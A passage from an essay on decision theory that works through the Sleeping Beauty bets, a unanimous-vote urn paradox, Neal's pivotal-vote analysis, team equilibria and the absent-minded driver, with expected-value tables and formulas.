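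The pattern appears in the Sleeping Beauty problem with a bet devised by the philosopher Rachael Briggs (2010). DiGiovanni's paraphrase of the bet includes a small variable sum, set here at 10 cents. On each awakening, Beauty can accept a bet that loses $19.90 on heads and wins $5.10 on tails. If she always accepts, she wins $10.20 in total on tails. The table gives the value of accepting for each combination of probability rule and responsibility rule, next to the corresponding values for the urn game.

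| Weight given to each world | Credit taken for the result | Yes in the urn game | Briggs's bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior times number of choosers | All of it | +$5.60 | +$0.17 |
| Prior times number of choosers | One chooser's share | −$2.00 | −$3.23 |
| Prior alone | All of it | −$20.00 | −$4.85 |
| Prior alone | One chooser's share | −$12.67 | −$7.40 |

The second and third rows differ only by a constant factor, which is 10 for the urn game and 1.5, the expected number of awakenings, for Briggs's bet. Both methods count the number of choosers once. The first method counts it twice and accepts both bets. The last method never counts it and would give the wrong answer on other bets. For example, if the mostly-green urn paid $60 instead of $12, the joint plan would be worth +$4, but a green holder using the last method would still refuse.

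Armstrong's conclusion fits Sleeping Beauty better than it fits the marbles. A green holder's vote doesn't show whether she gives the mostly-green urn a probability of 0.9 or 0.5, but we could find out by seeing whether she would pay 80 cents for a private ticket on that urn.

### A defence of the evidential bettor

Briggs's example also contains an earlier bet. On Sunday, Beauty can accept a bet that wins $15.20 on heads and loses $14.90 on tails, with an expected value of +$0.15. A thirder who follows evidential decision theory accepts it, and then accepts the other bet whenever she wakes. She finishes with

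- 15.20 − 19.90 = −$4.70 on heads
- −14.90 + 10.20 = −$4.70 on tails

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The agent finds each bet acceptable, but together the bets are certain to lose money. Many philosophers take this to show that something is wrong with an agent who accepts them all.

DiGiovanni denies this by asking which acts are open to Beauty at each moment. If she can bind herself on Sunday, she compares whole plans using her Sunday beliefs, sees that the two bets together guarantee a loss, and commits to taking only the first. If she can't, she wakes up believing that tails is likelier than heads, and the second bet looks good whether or not she took the first. Either way, she doesn't knowingly choose the losing pair over something better. An opponent can object that she doesn't really endorse her update if she would commit to acting against it. DiGiovanni answers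 that evidential decision theory ranks only the acts still available, and that a commitment removes some of them. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* also denies that Beauty's vulnerability to Dutch books shows that she is irrational, at least if she is a halfer.

DiGiovanni also objects to choosing a rule for forming beliefs by how well it works with a decision theory. If evidential decision theorists shouldn't update on this sort of evidence and causal ones should, then a person unsure which theory is right would have to adjust her beliefs about a coin to match that uncertainty. Her beliefs would also vary with her altruism, since the betting results depend on whether she cares about her copies, and he finds this bizarre.

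The case about belief is stronger in the urn game, because hardly anyone disputes the 0.9 probability. The +5.60 is also a correct average over the games in which the player holds green. She never adds her figure to those of the other green holders, so she can fairly deny double counting. The double-counting diagnosis explains why her answer differs from the planners', but it doesn't identify an error in her calculation.

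If the players can make a binding agreement before the draw, DiGiovanni's agent agrees to refuse the bet, and it never goes ahead. But if they can't, and each player is certain that the others will vote as she does, all the green holders say yes and the group suffers the loss that the planners foresaw. DiGiovanni can accept that loss because he holds that a non-binding plan has no authority over later choices.

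The evidential bettor also uses the connection between the votes selectively. She counts the other green holders' votes because they reason as she does. Green holders would reason the same way in games where she drew red, and those games account for the planners' loss. She leaves those games out because she knows her ball is green. DiGiovanni, who gives no weight to worlds that didn't come about, would not ask her to include them.

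Giving up the update doesn't reliably protect evidential decision theorists from losing bets either. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2017) constructs a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which they accept a losing set of bets whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument requires that an agent's act can be evidence about what she does when her information is different but "symmetric".

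The most cautious updating rule removes the conflict for copies in coloured rooms, but not for ordinary people with names who draw marbles. The rule excludes only the worlds in which nobody has your exact evidence. In the coloured rooms, some copy sees green walls however the digit comes out, so the probability stays at 0.5 and an evidential agent refuses the bet. With the marbles, each player's evidence is about a named person. Ann's is that Ann drew green, so the rule excludes every case in which she drew red, which raises her probability to 0.9. If she also expects Bob to reason as she does, evidential decision theory again values yes at +5.60.

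DiGiovanni describes a case in which not updating causes trouble because the choices are not tied closely enough. God picks one of ten people at random and flips a coin. On heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Each person in red can accept a deal that, in one version, pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. DiGiovanni stipulates that all those in red have exactly the same evidence, so under the cautious rule a person in red stays at 1/2. She may doubt that the others will choose as she does, or she may not care about their money. If she counts only her own result, the deal is worth

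(1/2)(5) − (1/2)(1) = +$2,

and she accepts. But before anyone had a jacket, the policy of accepting was worth (1/2)(1/10)(5) − (1/2)(1) = −$0.25 to each person. Someone who updates on her red jacket assigns heads a probability of 1/11. She values the deal at (1/11)(5) − (10/11)(1), or about −$0.45, and refuses it as the planners would have wanted.

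## What a single vote changes under the unanimity rule

Members of an ordinary group can vote differently even when they have the same evidence and the same aim. Radford Neal's *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* bases its answer to the paradox on this fact. Neal keeps the green holder's credence of 0.9 but replaces premise 2, the claim that the other green holders will decide as she does, with a probability p that any given one of them says yes. Her own vote has no effect on p, so she can ask, as a causal decision theorist would, what her one vote changes.

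Under the unanimity rule, a green holder can cancel the bet by saying no, which leaves the group with zero for certain. If she says yes, the bet goes ahead only if every other green holder also says yes. The $5.60 in the argument for betting is the value of the bet going ahead, which she cannot bring about alone.

### The value of one yes

Suppose the other green holders vote independently of one another. If the urn is mostly green, there are seventeen of them, and they all say yes with probability p^17. Her yes then wins the group $12. If the urn is mostly red, there is only one other green holder, who says yes with probability p, and her yes then costs the group $52. Weighting the two cases by her credences gives the expected value of a yes:

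E(p) = (0.9)(12)p^17 + (0.1)(−52)p = 10.80p^17 − 5.20p.

A no is worth zero whatever p is, so she should say yes only if E(p) is positive.

| p | Chance that all the others say yes, mostly-green urn | Same chance, mostly-red urn | Probability of the mostly-green urn, given that they all say yes | E(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (never happens) | $0 |
| 0.5 | 0.000008 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | −$2.60 |
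| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.63 | −$2.88 |
| 0.9553 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.81 | $0 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.88 | +$3.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | +$5.60 |

The argument for betting was based only on the bottom row. When p is between 0 and about 0.9553, a yes vote has a negative expected value. The group's expected loss is largest near p = 0.8, where it is $3.92.

A vote is pivotal if it changes whether the bet goes ahead. A green holder's vote is pivotal only when all the other green holders say yes. There is one other green holder if the urn is mostly red and seventeen if it is mostly green. If each says yes with probability p = 0.9, her vote is pivotal nine times in ten with the mostly-red urn but only about one time in six with the mostly-green one. The urn is probably mostly green, but in that case her vote seldom changes whether the bet goes ahead.

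The fourth column makes the same comparison in terms of probabilities. It comes from a further use of Bayes' rule:

P(mostly-green | I drew green and my vote is pivotal) = 0.9p^17 / (0.9p^17 + 0.1p).

The bet breaks even when the probability of the mostly-green urn is 0.8125, which the expression above reaches when p^16 = 5.20/10.80, or p ≈ 0.9553. If p is below about 0.87, a pivotal vote makes the mostly-red urn more likely, despite the green ball.

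She doesn't learn whether her vote is pivotal, so her credence in the mostly-green urn stays at 0.9, and she would still pay 80 cents for a private ticket on that urn. The smaller probability measures how good the bet is when her vote is pivotal, which is the only time her vote matters.

### If the others keep their promise

Suppose all twenty players have agreed to refuse, and our player believes that the others will keep the agreement. Then p = 0 and E(p) = 0. She would gain nothing by saying yes, because the others would block the bet. "Everyone refuses" is therefore an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Neal concludes that there is no reflective inconsistency, because the players can update to 0.9, choose by ordinary expected value and still have no incentive to depart from the plan.

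At p = 0, saying no is worth exactly as much as saying yes, so a green holder has no incentive to depart from the plan but also none to keep to it. In *Why Be Random?*, the philosopher Icard imagines a driver at an empty intersection who wants to pass a stop sign but worries about a hidden patrol officer. On a familiar Bayesian picture, the driver may let a coin decide only if stopping and passing look equally attractive. By that standard, a green holder who trusts her companions may say no, say yes or toss a coin. But if every green holder tossed a fair coin, the group would lose about $6.50 per game, nearly all of it from games in which the only two green holders both said yes.

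So the theory permits her to keep to the plan without recommending it. One way to break the tie is to admit that people make mistakes. Neal points out that there must realistically be some small probability that a green holder will depart from the agreement. If each of the others has a 2% chance of saying yes, then p = 0.02 and a yes is worth

10.80(0.02)^17 − 5.20(0.02) = −$0.104.

The first term is very small because seventeen people would have to make the same mistake at once, while the mostly-red urn requires only one mistake. So she has a reason to say no, worth about ten cents. Neal calls the refusal robust over a wide range of beliefs about the others, since E(p) stays negative until p is close to 1.

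The robustness depends on the mistakes being independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the argument for betting has convinced all the other green holders, and a 98% chance that it has convinced none of them. Each one still has a 2% chance of saying yes, but now

(0.02)(5.60) = +$0.112,

and the tie breaks towards yes. In general, if the others always vote together, a yes is worth 5.60p, which is positive whenever p is above zero. Slips of attention would be independent, or nearly so, but a persuasive argument that every green holder can work out for herself might well move many of them together. The small-error argument is good for the first kind of departure and unreliable for the second, and Neal's formula covers only the first.

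The tie depends on the payoffs, as the charity game shows. In that game, VillageReach gets nothing if the deciders' answers conflict. Suppose a decider expects any others to say "nay". If she says "nay" too, the charity gets $700. If she says "yea", it gets nothing when the coin landed tails, because the other eight disagree with her, and $100 when it landed heads, because she is the only decider. The expected donation from saying "yea" is therefore (0.9)(0) + (0.1)(100) = $10. Here the theory recommends the plan outright. It also identifies the error that the game's author wanted found. The $910 is correct for a decider who is sure that the others will say "yea", but she has no evidence that they will.

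### If everyone else says yes

At the other end of the table, E(1) = +$5.60, so a player who is sure that the others will say yes should say yes too. This is dadadarren's hard case again, in which the group loses $22.80 per game if Ann always refuses on green and $20 if she accepts. The reader who resisted this answer had asked Neal to imagine the group playing for a charity, which loses money on average if all the players say yes. Neal answered that the charity would lose even more if one player refused, because her vote counts only when she has a green ball, and then it is nine times as likely to block a win as a loss.

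Refusing starts to help only when enough players do it together, as the figures show for groups in which some named players always refuse on green and the rest always accept.

| Players who always refuse on green | Group's expected payoff per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$20.00 |
| 1 | −$22.80 |
| 2 | −$20.91 |
| 3 | −$18.61 |
| 10 | −$6.16 |
| 19 or 20 | $0 |

If one or two players refuse, the group does worse than if everyone accepts. At least three must refuse for the group to do better. "Everyone accepts" is therefore also an equilibrium, even though it loses the group $20 per game and every player knows that.

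Neal described people who were determined to take the bet as irrational, and said that a player would need unusually strong evidence to expect this of the others. His point about evidence is fair, but the charge of irrationality is harder to defend on his own analysis. If every player is sure that the others will accept, each is right to vote yes given what she expects, and her expectation is also correct, but the group still loses. The outcome depends on what the players expect of one another, and E(p) takes those expectations as an input.

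### Whether Neal changed the problem

Ape in the coat, one of the two writers whose solutions Neal had criticised, thought that Neal was analysing a different problem. The original problem had no condition that the players choose independently, and they had time to discuss the bet and agree on an answer. He also thought that Neal had moved the inconsistency from beliefs to actions. In his view, the puzzle is about what the players should do and whether they should use 50% or 90% to decide, whereas Neal had told them how to respond to what other people might do.

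Neal thought the 0.9 was beyond dispute. He replied that the open question is whether people who sensibly agreed on an act will change their minds after an event they had fully foreseen. He could not see what problem would remain if the description ruled out a change of mind. He suspected that Ape in the coat simply wanted to exclude the possibility that different people with green balls might act differently, although in reality they may.

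Neal had already partly blamed the paradox on this idea, saying that Yudkowsky and Ape in the coat both treated the green holders as one person making one decision. He accepted that identical computer programs with identical inputs would all act alike, but thought we could learn almost nothing about people from such a case. He argued that there is little reason to run the same program twice on the same inputs, except to guard against hardware errors, and that it would be odd to count the duplicate runs as separate people. Ape in the coat replied that the scenario wasn't unrealistic, since anybody could code it today. He added that a mathematical model doesn't become wrong because another one fits more real cases.

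Neal's argument is stronger in the marbles case. The players are twenty ordinary people, and the rules don't force them to vote alike or keep to their agreement. But the complaint about independence has some merit. As the two kinds of 2% doubt showed, whether a player's yes is worth more than nothing can depend on how the others' votes are related to one another, even if none of them is related to hers. Predicting what the others will do also isn't enough for someone who has to advise all twenty players at once, since the advice will change the prediction.

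Ape in the coat also misread E(p). Since the curve is highest at p = 1, he asked whether the players should always take the bet, and if not, whether twenty people with separate random number generators could beat a plain refusal by accepting 90% or 99% of the time. E(p) gives the value of one player's yes after a green ball, with the others' behaviour fixed. The value of a plan for all of them, before the draw, is a different function:

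V(p) = (1/2)(12)p^18 + (1/2)(−52)p^2 = 6p^18 − 26p^2.

Because p^18 is never larger than p^2, V(p) is never above −20p^2, so the group loses money on average at every p above zero. At p = 0.99 it loses about $20.48 per game, slightly more than if everyone always accepts.

### A penalty for conflicting answers

Yudkowsky noticed that causal decision theorists need a way to predict how the others will vote. In a parenthesis in his original post, he offered them an extra rule, such as "If conflicting answers are delivered, everyone loses $50". He reasoned that if they could handle a simple game in which a unanimous yes pays $10, a unanimous no costs $5 and a conflict costs $50, they could presumably handle this problem. In his paperclip version, the experimenter also penalizes disagreement, by destroying five paperclips.

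Ape in the coat cited the penalty as a reason to doubt Neal's method. Neal answered that the penalty was an optional addition to the basic problem, and that his method handles it easily anyway, because it makes a yes even less attractive to someone who expects the others to refuse. A fine of $50 for each of twenty people comes to $1,000. If the others are sure to say no, a yes is certain to cause a conflict and lose $1,000, whichever urn is in play, while a no loses nothing. The penalty therefore removes the tie at p = 0 and gives the player a strong reason to keep to the plan, without any appeal to small errors.

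The penalty encourages the opposite agreement just as much. If the others are sure to say yes, a yes is worth +$5.60 and a no now costs $1,000. If each of the others independently votes yes with probability p, the fine lowers the point above which yes is the better answer from p ≈ 0.955 to p ≈ 0.51. A green holder who thinks each of the others is 60% likely to accept should therefore refuse in Neal's game but accept in the game with the fine. The rule makes it easier for the players to agree, but it doesn't make them more likely to choose the better agreement. It can also do harm. Neal showed that when the payoffs are reversed, the best plan has the players randomise, and a fine for disagreement would penalise them for following it.

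### Dadadarren's doubt

Dadadarren, who supports causal decision theory, welcomed most of this. He agreed that assuming everyone decides alike is deeply problematic, but he questioned the assumption that the others will stick to the plan. He argued that this can't be the only rational expectation, and that a player who expects the others to depart from the plan may have to depart from it too. He thought Neal had removed the inconsistency by replacing one assumption about the other players with another, and he hesitated to call the result a perfect resolution.

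He raised the doubt about the reversed payoffs, where the plan is to accept with a probability of about 0.955 and any departure by the others gives a player a reason to change her own vote. In the original game, by contrast, a green holder who thinks the others will break the agreement independently should still refuse, even if she puts the chance as high as 95% for each of them. Refusing may stop being her best choice mainly if she thinks they may all abandon the agreement together.

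The discussion before the draw gives her some reason to doubt this. Twenty people who have worked out that a unanimous yes loses $20, and have told one another that they will refuse, have evidence that strangers would lack about how the others will vote. In this account the agreement matters only because it makes refusals likely. If a player learned that the others had changed their minds, the agreement would give her no reason to refuse alone.

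Neal found it a little disappointing that, because of the tie in the reversed game, Bayesian theory doesn't positively recommend the agreed strategy. Dadadarren replied that the theory doesn't have to, because a player's personal strategy need not match the coordination strategy.

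## When the best joint plan is also stable

Neal's E(p) for a single yes is a constant multiple of the slope of V(p), the plan's value to the planners when every player says yes with probability p. This is why players who update have no reason to abandon the best plan.

### The slope of the plan

The two formulas are

V(p) = 6p^18 − 26p^2

E(p) = 10.80p^17 − 5.20p.

Differentiating V gives the rate at which the plan's value changes as p rises:

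V′(p) = 108p^17 − 52p = 10E(p).

The factor of 10 is the expected number of green holders. Suppose all twenty players raise their probability of saying yes by a tiny amount, ε. Each has an even chance of drawing green, and if she does, her change is worth ε × E(p) to the group. So each player contributes (1/2) × ε × E(p), and the twenty together contribute 10 × ε × E(p). This sum ignores cases in which the change alters two votes at once, but their probability is of order ε^2, so they become negligible as ε shrinks.

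E(p) uses the green holder's credence of 0.9 and V(p) uses the planners' 0.5, but E(p) always has the same sign as the slope of V(p). Suppose the planners choose the p that maximizes V. If that p lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope there is zero, so E(p) is zero and a green holder is indifferent between yes and no. If it is 0, V can't be rising there, so a yes is worth no more than a no. If it is 1, V can't be falling there, so a yes is worth at least as much as a no. In all three cases, a green holder who expects the others to follow the plan gains nothing by departing from it.

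### Any game with a shared payoff

The result extends beyond urns to any game in which all players receive the same payoff and start with the same probabilities. A plan gives each player a policy, and these policies may differ. Suppose that no other plan has a higher expected payoff, but that Ann makes an observation and updates her credences. Holding the other players' policies fixed, she now expects to gain an amount g by deviating from the plan.

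Now compare the original plan with one that differs only in what Ann does after that observation. Whenever she observes something else, both plans lead to the same result. When she does make the observation, the new plan is better by g on average. Hence

value of new plan = value of old plan + P(Ann makes the observation) × g.

If g were above zero, the new plan would be better than the old one, but we assumed that no plan is. So g is at most zero, and Ann has nothing to gain.

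The proof assumes that Ann's observation is independent of what she would do after it, that the others' choices stay fixed when hers changes, and that all players receive the same payoff. A green holder who values her yes at +$5.60 because she expects everyone to match it is considering a change to many votes, so the theorem doesn't apply to her calculation. It also doesn't apply to a prisoner's dilemma, where payoffs differ between players and each gains by breaking the best joint plan, which is to cooperate.

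Marschak and Radner made the basic point in 1972, in their work on the economics of teams. But it doesn't cover a group that has to give everybody the same instruction, because such a group can't change Ann's instruction alone. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) addressed this case in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. They proved that if interchangeable players share a strategy, and no small change to it would help, then no player can gain by deviating alone, even by a large deviation. Their proof generalises the argument with ε. If one player could gain by switching to some act, then all of them could shift a little probability towards that act, and the group would gain, because the chance of altering two players' acts at once would be negligible. If the players' payoffs differ slightly, any incentive to deviate remains correspondingly small.

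Voting theory has used the same property of common-interest games. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, voters who want the same thing but have different evidence get a better result on average by voting than any one of them would alone. "Naive" versions of the theorem assume that people vote sincerely, for whatever their own evidence favours, but a voter who considers when her vote would decide the outcome may vote differently. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, showed that every naive version has a counterpart for strategic voters, because the best plan does at least as well as sincere voting and is an equilibrium.

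A majority vote among all twenty players would fit the jury theorem perfectly. If those with green balls voted yes and those with red balls voted no, the group would take the bet with the mostly-green urn and refuse it with the mostly-red one. It would earn an average of $6, compared with $2.80 if Ann decided alone. Under the actual rules, only people whose evidence favours yes can vote, so sincere voting loses an average of $20. McLennan's argument still guarantees that the best plan is stable, and under these rules the best plan is to refuse.

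### Stable plans that lose money

The converse of the theorem is false, so a stable plan may not be the best joint plan. V is zero at p = 0, falls to about −$21.09 at p ≈ 0.9553, and rises to −$20 at p = 1. Universal acceptance, the equilibrium that loses $20, is therefore only a local maximum, and lowering p slightly from 1 increases the group's loss.

The bottom of the valley, at p = 0.9553, is also an equilibrium. E(p) is zero there, so a green holder who expects the others to say yes with that probability may as well do the same, even though it is the worst shared probability for the group. Emmons and colleagues give a simpler case with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one to work, each so large that it needs both taxis. If each taxi picks a destination by tossing a coin, neither can improve the expected result by changing its own choice, but the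 expected result would improve if both became equally more likely to pick the same destination.

So people who update and choose causally can end up at $0, −$20 or −$21.09, depending on what they expect one another to do, and their method alone does not ensure that they end up at $0.

Talking before the draw lets the players agree on which equilibrium to choose. All twenty prefer zero to −$20, so they have no conflict of interest about the choice. A player who follows updateless decision theory gets the same answer without a discussion, because she looks for the highest point of V, not just any point from which she wouldn't want to move alone. This gives her method an advantage in selecting a plan, but players who can meet beforehand can get the same advantage by talking.

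Game theorists use trembling-hand perfection as a standard test for discarding fragile equilibria. An equilibrium passes if each player's strategy is still a best reply when the others occasionally make independent mistakes, for some pattern of mistakes that can be made arbitrarily rare. Universal refusal passes because independent mistakes break the tie in favour of no, as they did in Neal's argument. Unfortunately, universal acceptance also passes. Yes is still the better answer if each of the other players has less than about a 4.5% chance of mistakenly saying no.

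The test does rule out some equilibria. Suppose Ann always says yes on green and the other nineteen always refuse. The bet never goes ahead, because both urns supply at least one green holder besides Ann, and nobody can do better by changing alone. But if the others might say yes by mistake, Ann does better to refuse, because a single mistake is enough to complete a disastrous bet on the mostly-red urn. Trembling-hand perfection therefore rules out this harmless equilibrium but not the one that costs $20.

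### Reversed payoffs

"Everyone refuses" is such a tidy solution that one might take it for a general principle about bets of this kind. Neal's variation shows otherwise. He kept the unanimity rule but reversed the payoffs, so that the group wins $3 for each red ball and loses $1 for each green one. A unanimous yes now costs $12 if the urn is mostly green and earns $52 if it is mostly red, and the value of the plan changes sign:

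R(p) = −V(p) = 26p^2 − 6p^18.

If everyone always says yes, the group earns an average of $20. If each green holder instead says yes with probability 0.9553, the average rises to $21.09. Occasional refusals help because eighteen green holders are less likely than two to all say yes. At this probability, the bet goes ahead about 91% of the time with the mostly-red urn, where the group wants it, but only about 44% of the time with the mostly-green one.

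Neal compared only plans that give everyone the same probability. If the players can take different roles, they should name one person, say Ann, who always refuses, and have the rest always accept. The bet then goes ahead only if Ann has drawn red, which happens nine times in ten with the mostly-red urn and one time in ten with the mostly-green one:

(1/2)(9/10)(52) + (1/2)(1/10)(−12) = 23.40 − 0.60 = +22.80.

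In the original game, Ann's refusal cost the group money when everybody else was determined to accept. With the payoffs reversed, the same refusal blocks a loss nine times as often as a win.

Naming Ann also removes the tie that Neal found disappointing. When everybody says yes with probability 0.9553, a green holder has no reason to prefer yes, no or the agreed mixture. Under the plan with roles, each player has a definite reason to follow it. If Ann draws green, saying yes would be worth (0.9)(−12) + (0.1)(52) = −$5.60, so she says no. If Bob draws green, his vote matters only when Ann has red. Her red ball and his green one are equally strong evidence for opposite urns, so in those cases the two urns are equally likely, the reversed bet is worth +$20, and Bob should say yes.

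The difference between the two plans is typical. Emmons and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of games, the best shared strategy is stable against small joint departures, in which players change in different ways, if and only if it involves no randomising. If it does, one player's departure can give another a strict preference, as dadadarren worried it would in Neal's game. They also ran learning algorithms on games with two to five players, two to five acts and randomly drawn payoffs, and found that the best shared strategy was unstable in this way in 36% to 60% of them, depending on the game's size.

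The players could choose the refuser by lot before the draw and still expect $22.80. This requires coordination and differs from giving each green holder a private random device. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) similarly distinguishes choosing a complete plan at random from randomising separately at each decision. The two are equivalent only for a player who remembers everything.

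### When one yes is enough

Ape in the coat objected to Neal with another variation, which keeps the original payoffs but lets the bet go ahead if at least one green holder says yes. He thought this rule would make a randomised plan useless. Another participant replied that the rule makes such a plan useful, because eighteen people who each say yes 1% of the time will produce at least one yes far more often than two people will. Ape in the coat conceded the point.

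Under this rule the value of the plan is

6[1 − (1 − p)^18] − 26[1 − (1 − p)^2].

The group's expected gain is about 48 cents at p = 0.01 and peaks at $1.09 when p ≈ 0.045. At that peak, the bet goes ahead about 56% of the time with the mostly-green urn and 9% of the time with the mostly-red one. As before, the group does better if its members take different roles. If only Ann may say yes and everyone else always refuses, the expected gain is $2.80, the same as in a game with a single named voter.

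These figures are $20 lower than those from the reversed game. If q = 1 − p is the probability of saying no, the formula becomes R(q) − 20, because the group in effect starts with the whole bet, worth −$20, and needs a unanimous no to cancel it. Cancelling saves $52 with the mostly-red urn and gives up $12 with the mostly-green one, which match the payoffs in the reversed game.

| Game | Best fixed answer for everyone | Best shared probability of yes | Best plan with different roles |
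|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs, all green holders must say yes | $0 (no) | $0 (p = 0) | $0 |
| Reversed payoffs, all green holders must say yes | $20 (yes) | $21.09 (p ≈ 0.955) | $22.80 (one named player refuses) |
| Original payoffs, one yes is enough | $0 (no) | $1.09 (p ≈ 0.045) | $2.80 (one named player decides) |

The three right-hand columns assume different abilities. Copies that run the same deterministic program on the same input can use only the first. If they also have independent random devices, they can use the second. The third requires a way to distinguish the players, such as names, and an agreement about who does what. There are twenty equally good ways to choose the decider in the last game, so even a group of updateless reasoners would have to settle on one. The original game is unusual in that "never bet" is the best plan in all three columns.

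"Never bet" isn't even stable when one yes is enough. A green holder who is sure that the others will refuse can bring about the bet by herself, and it is worth +$5.60 to her. By the theorem, she can gain by deviating only if some other plan is better than "never bet". Here the better plan is to let one named player say yes if she holds green. If every green holder says yes, the group's expected result is −$20 again.

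Universal acceptance is also an equilibrium under this rule, since no single vote matters when everybody else says yes. But this bad equilibrium, which passed the trembling-hand test under unanimity, fails it here. A green holder's yes makes a difference only if all the others have said no by mistake. That takes one mistake with the mostly-red urn and seventeen with the mostly-green one, so she should say no.

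### The absent-minded driver

Economists found this conflict between a plan and its execution in a one-person problem more than a decade before Yudkowsky's post. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagined a driver in a bar planning his trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

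Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If he continues with probability c at each exit he reaches, the plan is worth

D(c) = 4c(1 − c) + c^2 = 4c − 3c^2,

which is greatest at c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Now he reaches an exit. He is certain to reach the first one and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so his credence that this is the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Suppose he reconsiders, and assumes that whatever new probability x he picks will govern this exit and any exit still to come. His expected payoff is

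0.6(4x − 3x^2) + 0.4(4 − 3x) = 1.6 + 1.2x − 1.8x^2,

which is greatest at x = 1/3. He now wants to continue half as often as he planned, although he has learned nothing that he did not expect to learn.

The remedy resembles the one for the urn game. Piccione and Rubinstein proposed that the driver should consider changing only his present act, and assume that he will follow the original plan if he has to choose again. Exiting is then worth (0.6)(0) + (0.4)(4) = 1.6. Continuing is worth

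0.6[(1/3)(4) + (2/3)(1)] + (0.4)(1) = 1.6,

so he has no reason to depart from the plan. The slope identity holds here too. With the plan set at c, the gain from continuing instead of exiting, on this one occasion, is (4 − 6c)/(1 + c), and

D′(c) = 4 − 6c = (1 + c) × (4 − 6c)/(1 + c).

The multiplier 1 + c is the number of exits he expects to reach, just as 10 was the expected number of green holders.

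Piccione and Rubinstein proved that any optimal plan passes this test of one change at a time, but they also found some appeal in the assumption that a driver who changes his mind now would change it in the same way at the next exit. A driver who reasons like that would stick only to a plan to exit five times in nine, which earns about 1.19. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that the considerations at the planning stage differ from those at the moment of action, but deny that there is any paradox or inconsistency. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues that such problems should be described so that no single route passes through two decision points that the decision-maker can't tell apart. The urn game already meets this condition if we treat its players as twenty separate people.

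The players can also be treated as one decision-maker. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell (1957) with the idea that a forgetful person can represent an organisation whose agents have the same interests but cannot communicate. Isbell also showed that private randomising can beat every fixed plan only if the decision-maker may face the same situation twice without knowing it. This explains the reversed game. When all the green holders must follow one rule, they are in the same position as the absent-minded driver, and randomising helps. Once they have names and separate instructions, a plan without randomising does at least as well, and the plan in which Ann is the one who refuses does better.

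Milano and Perea (2024) propose a dissenting solution in *Rational updating at the crossroads*. Their driver is uncertain about both his final destination and the time, and he rules out only the case in which he has already left at the first exit. They conclude that he should continue with a probability of about 0.53. Maximising D(c)/(1 + c), the plan's value divided by the number of exits he expects to reach, gives the same figure. They argue that only this answer protects him from a series of bets that is sure to lose money, and that it is consistent over time. However, it lowers his expected payoff per trip from about 1.33 to about 1.28. The dispute arises because the driver's choice affects how many exits he will see. In the urn game, the number of green holders does not depend on how anybody votes, so the two ways of counting can't give different answers.

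A forgetful driver can also get stuck with a worse plan, as the twenty players can. Suppose he gets 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for taking the second and 2 for continuing past both to the motel. His best plan is to continue both times. But if his plan is to exit, he knows on reaching an exit that it is the first, and that if he continues he will exit at the second and get 0. So he exits and gets 1, and changing his choice at only one exit would not help him.

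In 2016, Jessica Taylor proved a theorem about agents who remember nothing and must act on what they currently observe. Every policy that updateless decision theory could recommend to such an agent is also one that a causal decision theorist could follow, if the theorist weights each possible situation by the number of times they expect to be in it. Emmons and colleagues cite her proof as similar to theirs. This weighting gives the driver the credence of 0.6 and a green holder the usual 0.9. The converse is false, because the causal theorist could also follow policies that updateless decision theory rejects, such as universal acceptance.

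The theorem also covers counterfactual mugging if Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent. When Omega asks her for $100, she may be the real agent after heads or the copy after tails. If both are equally likely, and the copy cares about the real agent's money, paying has an expected value of (1/2)(−100) + (1/2)(10,000) = +$4,950, so a causal decision theorist pays. But she pays because she doesn't know whether she is the real agent or the copy, and she loses this reason if Omega predicts her choice without running a copy.

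Recent work uses this connection routinely. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) treats a forgetful player as a team of agents who act separately, and reports that causal and evidential decision theory have the same equilibria whenever no player can face the same situation twice without knowing it. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) studies a bargaining model in which one side loses track of time, and finds that the equilibria chosen in advance are the same as those chosen during play.

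Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, use the slope identity in its general form. The expected value of a plan is a polynomial in the probabilities it assigns to acts, as V and D are, and a causal decision theorist's payoff from a single deviation equals the corresponding partial derivative. Her equilibria are therefore the points where the slope is not positive in any available direction. They include every best plan, but also lower local maxima and even local minima, such as the one at p ≈ 0.9553. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, which means that no fast method is known, and a commercial solver that searches for it failed to finish on all but tiny examples. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested methods that look only for equilibria on 61 problems, and found one family that was often orders of magnitude faster than the usual methods.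 These methods are not guaranteed to reach the best plan. In the urn game, one that started near p = 1 would move to universal acceptance and stop there, with an expected value $20 below that of a plan the twenty players can find with simple arithmetic.

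## The puzzle of the hats: credences that should not be used as betting rates

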